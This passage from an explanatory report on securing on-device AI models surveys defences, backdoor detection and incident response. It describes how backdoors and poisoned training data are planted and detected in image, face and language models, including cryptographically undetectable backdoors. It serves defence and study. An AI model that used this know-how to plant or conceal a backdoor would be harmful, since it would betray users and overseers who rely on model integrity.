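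The time added by hashing depends mostly on when the server calculates the hash. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while rereading the whole file afterwards added up to 53%. The difference matters for very large models, such as a 140 GB one that took 40.7 minutes to download in the tests. Many models in phone apps are only a few megabytes, and a modern phone can hash one in a fraction of a second, so speed is a poor reason to leave out the check.

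The proposed server check also leaves a gap because it runs once, before the model starts. Another program with access to the same storage could change the file afterwards, and if the main program crashes and restarts by itself, it uses the stored file again without a new check.

### Detecting a rebuilt app

Android's signature check doesn't prevent repackaging, because an attacker can give the rebuilt app a valid signature using their own key. According to Android's documentation, developers can create their own certificates, and the system doesn't check them with a central authority. Android won't install the rebuilt app as an update to the genuine one, because the keys differ, but this doesn't protect a user who hasn't yet installed the genuine app.

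Some apps in the DeepPayload survey check for the developer's signature when they start, but a patient attacker can find and remove that check. A stronger design makes the model depend on the genuine app. In MMGuard, a research system described by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the model takes the owner's signature as an extra input, so that the app and model authenticate each other. An attacker can still study both the app and the model, so this design makes tampering harder but doesn't rule it out.

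Delivery through an app store can also help. If Google's delivery system doesn't recognise an app, for example because the user installed it from elsewhere, it won't send a later model until the user confirms, which also updates the app. An attacker can avoid this check by putting the altered model in the rebuilt package. On iPhones, rebuilt apps are harder to spread because they need an Apple-issued certificate.

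### Running the model in protected hardware

Even if the app loads the right file, an attacker who controls the operating system might change the model in memory. Most modern phones have a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the main processor that the ordinary operating system can't read or change. Some also have a secure element, a separate chip with stronger protection.

Running a language model in the protected area is difficult because the model needs a lot of memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *TZ-LLM* that a simple design added 11.6 seconds of preparation before a model with 8 billion weights could start. The design also couldn't use the phone's AI chip, so processing a 512-token question took 164 seconds.

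The improved system loads each part of the model shortly before it's needed and shares the AI chip between the protected and ordinary areas. Compared with running the models outside the protected area, the first word of an answer took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, depending on the model and the task, and the rest of the text was produced 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Most users would probably accept these delays. However, the researchers tested the system on a development board with a modified operating system, and an app developer can't add such a system to customers' phones without the manufacturer's help.

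Wang and colleagues designed the system to keep the weights secret, not to detect a replaced model. It stores the model encrypted, but some kinds of encryption don't reveal whether someone has changed the file. A supplier who says a model "runs in secure hardware" should be able to say whether the hardware checks the model's signature before running it.

Some systems save time by doing only the lighter calculations in the protected area. They disguise the weights, send the heavy calculations to an ordinary chip, and undo the disguise afterwards. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness shared by several such methods, which the researchers used to make working copies of the protected models. They also developed a better disguise, but tested it only against their own attack.

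These tests concern theft. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker watches the calculations without interfering, so even a disguise that passed the tests would be weak evidence that nobody could alter the model's answers.

### Why most defences address theft

The emphasis on secrecy is common. Tsiatsikas and colleagues give a total of 71 papers for their review, but their account of the selection lists 61, and the difference may be the ten earlier surveys that they also discuss. Of the 61, 17 describe attacks and 44 describe defences:

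| What the defence mainly protects against | Papers |
|---|---|
| Theft of the model | 27 |
| Loss of private data | 10 |
| Changes to the model or its results | 3 |
| Physical attacks | 3 |

Of the defence papers Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, 61% are about theft, though their abstract gives the share as half and their conclusion gives it as around two thirds. Two of the three papers on integrity concern very small devices, such as sensors, rather than phones. They report that in one of these two papers, the hardware monitors the memory that holds the model and blocks any attempt to write to it.

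The imbalance may make protection seem scarcer than it is, because checking a signature is an established technique that rarely needs a new research paper. Developers also have a commercial reason to pay for secrecy, since they lose money when a rival copies a model, while patients or bank customers may suffer most of the harm from an altered one.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern. They divide existing defences into disguising the model, restricting who can run it, using protected hardware, and adding watermarks that identify stolen copies. They consider these defences partial and often costly. A watermark, for instance, helps a developer prove ownership but doesn't stop an app from loading a different model.

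### How many apps use trusted hardware

Protected hardware can also store the keys that an app uses to sign messages or decrypt files. This is much easier than running a whole model there, but many developers don't do it. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) analysed about 490,000 Android apps with at least 10,000 downloads each. Where developers said the apps handled sensitive data, 56.3% of the apps didn't use this hardware, and only 5.03% used a secure element.

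Actual use may be even lower, because the researchers counted any app whose code contained even one reference to the hardware. In the apps that used it, 94.7% of the places where the code set up a key were in components from other companies, so some developers may not have chosen the protection deliberately. The survey measured how apps store keys, not how they protect models. An app without trusted hardware might still check its model's signature, which requires only a public key.

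Secure elements are slow, which may discourage some developers from using them. On a Pixel 8, encrypting 1 MiB took about 3 seconds, and creating one common type of key took more than 9. Encrypting a 10 MiB model at that rate would take about half a minute. The trusted area of the main processor was much faster, and Blessing and colleagues found it practical for most apps. A developer who wants the secure element's stronger protection can use it to protect a small key and let the main processor handle the model.

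### Requiring attestation from the phone

A bank that accepts a face match from a customer's phone has to know whether the phone ran the approved model. It can ask for attestation, which typically works like this:

1. The bank's server sends the phone a new random number.
2. The phone's protected hardware signs a statement that includes this number and describes the software on the phone.
3. The server checks the signature, the number and the description.
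4. The server accepts the face match only if all three are right.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old statement from an unaltered phone. The description is the weak point, because it may identify the operating system and the app but not a model the app downloaded later. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a research design for small devices that solves this with two signed statements, one about the device and one about the model. In the toy example, the server would then receive 29 instead of 27 and reject the result.

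The server also needs evidence that the answer came from that model. Blessing and colleagues point out that an attacker with full control of the operating system can't copy a key out of trusted hardware but can still use it. The attacker might get the phone to sign "accepted" when the face didn't match. To prevent this, the protected area would have to run the model and sign the answer itself, which few apps could do today. It would also need a picture that really came from the camera.

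Attestation can also exclude honest customers. Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% of Android devices had a secure element in 2023, compared with 96% of iPhones. A bank that required one would turn away many people, so it might offer them another way to log in. An attacker could then choose that route, so the reviewer should check that it isn't much weaker. For a decision as important as opening a bank account, it may be simpler to run the model on the bank's server.

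### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the file is unchanged since someone approved it, not that the approved model was clean. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who adds a backdoor while compressing a model can still give the result a valid signature. Repeating the compression would expose that change, but not a backdoor already in the original model.

Only testing for planted behaviour before approval could keep such a model out of an app. The signature would still help afterwards, because investigators could use it to establish that the backdoor was there before the developer signed the file.

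## Testing for hidden behaviour and responding to a compromise

Developers usually approve a model after measuring its accuracy on labelled pictures. A well-made backdoor hardly changes that figure, because the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

When Li and colleagues added DeepPayload to the smallest of their five image models, its accuracy on 2,000 pictures fell from 65.3% to 64.2%. It answered 1,284 pictures correctly instead of 1,306. A tester who saw only the lower score would have little reason for suspicion, because any score from a sample varies by chance. If p is the accuracy and n the number of pictures, the typical variation is:

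√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.653 × 0.347 / 2,000) = 0.011, or about 1.1 percentage points

The backdoor's effect is about the same size. An unaltered model with a true accuracy of 65.3% would score 64.2% or less in about 15% of such tests.

A larger test helps only a little. If the tester uses different pictures for the approved and deployed copies, they need about 30,000 per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.1-point fall in accuracy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An attacker can also train a better trigger detector, and if it never responded to ordinary pictures, accuracy wouldn't fall at all.

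### Comparing outputs one by one

A much stronger test is to run the approved and deployed copies on the same pictures and compare each answer. At DeepPayload's false-alarm rate of roughly 1.7%, about 34 of the 2,000 answers would change. An accuracy test would count only the 22 or so that change from right to wrong, because the other 12 change from one wrong answer to another.

Two identical copies of a model running on the same device should give the same answers, so even one difference needs an explanation. A tester using 200 ordinary pictures would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one difference.

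The tester should compare the two copies' scores as well as their final answers, because BARWM, which retrains the model, would probably change many scores slightly even where the answer stayed the same. Scores can also differ because phones round numbers differently, so the tester should run both copies on the same phone and in the same compressed format.

If the reviewer can read the model file, checking its hash is quicker than comparing outputs and catches changes that the comparison would miss. If a trigger detector responded to one ordinary picture in 100,000, a test on 2,000 pictures would have only a 2% chance of detecting it. Comparing outputs is most useful when the file is on somebody else's server, when a vendor has encrypted it, or when an attacker may have altered the code around the model.

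### Looking for a backdoor without a clean copy

A developer who downloads a model may have no clean copy to compare it with. Reviewers can look for planted behaviour in several ways, and the choice depends largely on what they can access.

| Method | What the reviewer needs | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the structure | A readable model file | A backdoor in the weights |
| Search for triggers | A model they can analyse mathematically, and some clean pictures | A trigger unlike those in the search |
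| Compare with an independent model | The outputs of both models | The same backdoor in both models |
| Inspect the training pictures | The training data | Very faint triggers, and changes made after training |
| Inspect the model's internal activity | The model and all of its training data | Some heavily poisoned data |

Li and colleagues suggest scanning models for unusual structures, since popular designs have a lot in common. They didn't build or test a scanner, but DeepPayload's extra path from input to output would be a good target. They also suggest that developers disguise their models by adding useless connections. That would make a scan harder, so a reviewer should ask for the undisguised version.

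### Searching for triggers in face models

A backdoor can let a small change to the input produce the attacker's chosen answer. Normally, a face-recognition model would identify everybody as Anna only if their pictures were changed a lot. If the model has a backdoor for Anna, adding a small pattern to each picture may be enough, so a reviewer can check for backdoors by searching for such patterns.

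Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, looked for triggers that a person could wear. Their method has three steps:

1. For each person the model can recognise, calculate a pattern that makes the model give that person's name for other people's pictures.
2. Search a collection of 50 hats, masks, sunglasses, bow ties and false moustaches for objects that resemble the pattern.
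3. Paste each object onto clean pictures and measure how often the model gives that name.

The researchers tested this method on 50 models, each with a different trigger. In 74% of cases, its top five candidates included an object of the right type and colour. A brute-force search, which pasted every object at many positions and sizes, succeeded in 56% of cases. When the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the success rates fell to 68% for the method and 38% for the brute-force search.

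The method did much worse when the trigger was a combination, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie. It identified the right objects for only two of ten such models, and brute force identified none. But the objects it found still fooled the models 89% of the time on average, so a reviewer can show that something is wrong without finding the exact trigger.

Deciding whether a model has a backdoor in the first place is harder. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored models, Raj and colleagues report detecting 94% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagging 50% of the clean ones. The 94% can't be a simple count out of ten, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The researchers think the false alarms reveal accidental weaknesses in the clean models, which may be worth fixing. Even so, the false alarms make the result hard to use. If one model in 100 had a planted backdoor, only about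 one in 54 flagged models would have one.

Li and colleagues object that such methods weren't designed for released models, because they need training or many test pictures. This is less of an obstacle now that researchers can convert most TFLite models back into a trainable form. A more serious limitation is that Raj and colleagues tested models that choose from a fixed list of people. A typical face login produces an embedding instead, so there is no list of names to search.

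### Checking a face login with a second model

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, designed a check for models that produce embeddings. The system sends each picture to two face models from different sources. Their embeddings aren't directly comparable, so a simple calculation first translates one into the other's format:

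translated embedding = W × embedding + c

The researchers set the numbers in W and c using face pictures without names. The system then measures the cosine similarity between the two embeddings and flags the picture if the similarity is too low.

In the earlier face login example, the backdoored model returned (2, 2, 1) for a stranger with the trigger. Suppose the second model's translated embedding is (−1, 2, 2), which is the stranger's real embedding. The similarity between the two is only 4/9, or 0.44, so the models' outputs correspond to different people. To avoid this mismatch, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both models.

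The results depend heavily on how many false alarms the operator accepts. These figures cover ten combinations of models and triggers in which at least one model had a backdoor:

| Ordinary pictures wrongly flagged | Triggered pictures missed, on average | Best and worst combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 14.5% and 91.3% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 0.6% and 49.3% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0% and 12.8% |

The last setting catches most attacks, but it would make one genuine user in 20 log in another way. That would use up NIST's whole 5% allowance for failed matches. A bank might reasonably accept that when a customer registers a new phone, but not every time they check a balance. The triggers were digital patterns added to pictures, so the results may not hold for a sign or sticker in front of a camera.

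### Inspecting training data and internal activity

A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned examples instead of the trigger. In Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' *From Detection to Correction* (2025), five image-reading AI models each check a face picture for a suspicious feature, such as unusual make-up. The majority decides. If each model were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

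Wahida and colleagues report that their system detected and corrected poisoned pictures with 100% accuracy. The system tries to remove the trigger from a flagged picture instead of discarding the picture, which should reduce the harm when it wrongly flags someone's ordinary glasses or make-up. It would probably be less reliable against a trigger as faint as BARWM's.

Poisoned pictures can also produce unusual activity inside the model. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines two established ways of finding it. Spectral signature analysis finds the direction in which the internal activity for a label varies most, and ranks each picture by how far it lies along that direction. Activation clustering splits the pictures with each label into two groups and flags the smaller group if it contains no more than 35% of that label's pictures.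 The combined score is the average of the rank and the flag.

Tamang put a small white square in the corner of some training pictures, changed their labels, and trained each model five times. The detection score in this table is the chance that a poisoned picture ranks above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Training pictures | Share poisoned | How often the trigger worked | Detection score |
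|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.996 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1% | 91.7% | 0.968 |
| Animals and vehicles | 5% | 96.5% | 0.963 |
| Animals and vehicles | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 |

The failure in the last row is probably related to the 35% limit. If q is the target label's original share of the data and p is the share the attacker poisons, the poisoned fraction of that label is p / (q + p). For the animals and vehicles, this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 50%, so the poisoned pictures were no longer a small group. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 pictures. For the X-rays, the poisoned fraction was only 28%. Tamang couldn't explain why spectral analysis also failed.

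The X-ray results are encouraging, but the pictures were only 28 by 28 pixels and the trigger was crude. Clustering also raised false alarms in two of the five runs on clean pictures of animals and vehicles, flagging 3.0% of the pictures in one run and 3.5% in the other. Developers who adapt a public model usually can't use clustering, because they don't have the original training data.

### A limit on what testing can find

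No practical test exists for some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for two levels of access, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

At the lower level, the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. The attacker builds a check into the model so that it behaves normally unless the input carries a valid digital signature. Only the attacker has the signing key, so finding a working trigger would be as hard as forging a signature. This works for any model and, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse.

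At the higher level, the tester also has the structure, the weights and the training data. The proof for this level covers only certain simple models that use random numbers in training, and the attacker secretly chooses those numbers. For one type, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. For another, it assumes that a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables is hard to find.

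*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this stronger proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The models in phone apps have many layers and trained weights. Later researchers extended the result to any neural network, including language models, but their method relies on a form of cryptography that is still impractical.

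The proof rules out a general certificate that a model is clean, at least from a laboratory that can only query the model. Testing is still useful, because attacks such as DeepPayload are much easier to find.

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them. In earlier research that Li and colleagues cite, retraining prevented 94.1% of backdoor attacks, while removing little-used parts of the network could make it considerably less accurate. Souly and colleagues found that retraining can work slowly on language models.

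### Language models

The trigger for a language model's backdoor can be any phrase, so nobody can try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. A guided search can be much faster, but it won't always work. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier research on language models with backdoors that no efficient search can activate, even one with access to the weights. Those backdoors aren't fully undetectable, so a reviewer might still notice something odd in the model.

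Organisations often rely on red teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US health organisations that advises the government, recommends it for high-risk systems before launch, after major updates and at least once a year. The tests listed in its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) include hidden instructions and attempts to extract patients' data or produce harmful medical advice. They don't include a search for planted triggers, so a reviewer should ask whether the red team did one.

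### Noticing a compromise after release

Testing can miss a backdoor, so the developer also needs a way to notice one while the model is in use. The Council says the first signs may include automated alerts, clinician reports, vendor warnings and patient complaints.

Suppose an altered model reaches every user of a mole app through its normal download system and stays live for ten days. The app checks 2,000 people a day, 1% of whom have melanoma. As in the earlier example, the approved model detects 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 10% of users without melanoma. The altered model classifies the mole as benign whenever the photograph contains a ruler, as one in nine does.

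| Over ten days | Approved model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" answers | 2,160 | 1,920 |
| "Benign" answers | 17,840 | 18,080 |
| Melanomas called benign | 20 | 40 |

On the tenth day, a dermatologist reports two melanomas that the app had classified as benign, both photographed beside a ruler. The developer compares the model file from one patient's phone with the approved copy and finds that they differ.

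The developer could have noticed sooner by counting the "suspicious" answers. After three days there would be about 576 instead of the expected 648. That shortfall of 72 is three times the normal variation of 24. This check needs only a count of the answers, not photographs or confirmed diagnoses. A change in who uses the app could have the same effect, so after an alert the developer should compare the app's model with the approved one before concluding that someone has attacked the app.

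### Withdrawing the model

The Council recommends taking a compromised model out of use immediately, but preserving its weights, settings and logs before repairing anything. If the developer of a phone app sends out a clean model first, the update may overwrite the altered file on every phone and destroy the evidence of how the attack worked.

The app needs a way to stop giving answers until a clean model is ready. For example, it could check with the developer's server whether its model version is still allowed, and tell the user to see a doctor if it isn't. A phone without a connection can't make this check, so the developer has to decide how long the app may keep working offline.

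Developers may have trouble going back to the previous model, because an app that rejects old versions to protect against attackers would reject that one too. They can solve this by signing the old model again under a new version number. But they must first find out how the attack happened, because if someone poisoned the training data, the previous version may contain the same backdoor.

The Council requires the organisation to fix the cause and retest the model before returning it to use, both on the original benchmarks and on data that represents the period of the incident. Testing on the incident data is valuable here because photographs from those ten days include rulers. But the missed melanomas would again not show up in overall accuracy, so the developer would need to compare the answers one by one.

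### Rechecking past answers

The Council asks organisations to establish which patients the incident may have affected, which decisions relied on the model, and when the exposure began and ended. In this case, 18,080 people received a "benign" answer. If the developer still has their photographs, running the approved model on them would change 240 of those answers to "suspicious". These 240 people should be told first, because about 20 of them have melanoma, or one in 12, compared with one in 452 of all 18,080.

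The developer shouldn't tell the other 17,840 people that a new check has cleared them, because the approved model would also have missed 20 melanomas among them.

Many apps keep photographs only on the phone, which is better for privacy but makes this work harder. An update could run the approved model on the saved photographs and warn the user directly. If the photographs are gone, the developer has to warn all 18,080 people, including some who may have deleted the app.

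The period to recheck may also be longer than ten days, because it ends only when the last phone stops using the altered model. This is another reason to record the model version with each answer.

Other apps need different records:

| Model | What to recheck first | What the organisation must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Face login | New phones and large payments approved after a face match | The time, device and model version |
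| Fraud detection | Approved payments that the clean model would have stopped | The payment data |
| Credit scoring | Refusals as well as approvals | The applications |
| Marking | High marks as well as low ones, before the school awards places | The pupils' original answers |

A traffic-sign app leaves little to recheck, so the priority is to warn drivers not to rely on it.

### Whom to tell

The developer should first tell patients whose answers changed, in plain words, that the result they received on a certain date may be wrong and that a doctor should examine the mole. Clinics that use the app need to know at the same time, because their staff may be relying on its answers. The developer should also warn the supplier of any component involved, since other apps may contain the same model. Regulators may require separate reports, with their own deadlines.

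The Council says vendors should report a compromised model without unreasonable delay, and within 72 hours where the law or a contract requires notice. If the altered model in this app stayed in use for those 72 hours, it would check another 6,000 people and miss about six melanomas that the approved model would have caught. A clinic's contract should therefore require the vendor to warn the clinic immediately to stop using the model, and to send the full report later.

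### What the health guidance leaves open

The Council's guide is voluntary and is for organisations that provide health care, not for the developers of consumer apps. It recommends keeping a model's answer in the medical record if the answer informed a clinical decision. When a mole app tells someone at home that there is nothing to worry about, no clinician makes a decision, so there may be no record to recheck.

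The incident template also leaves the most difficult numbers for each organisation to choose. For example, it lists "Accuracy drop >X%" as a sign of model failure without giving a value for X. No value would work in the mole example, because overall accuracy rises. A developer would do better to set separate limits for the melanoma detection rate and the share of "suspicious" answers.

The template tells organisations to write their own procedures for containing an incident, assessing the harm and restoring the model. It doesn't cover how to confirm that a backdoor is gone, or which patients to contact first when there are too many to contact at once.

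More detailed advice may follow. In November 2025, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) announced plans for a separate playbook on recovering from AI incidents, emphasising secure, verifiable model backups. The playbook doesn't appear to be out yet. ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), an October post from the US health department's emergency preparedness agency, lists two AI guides that the Council published this year, but not the playbook.
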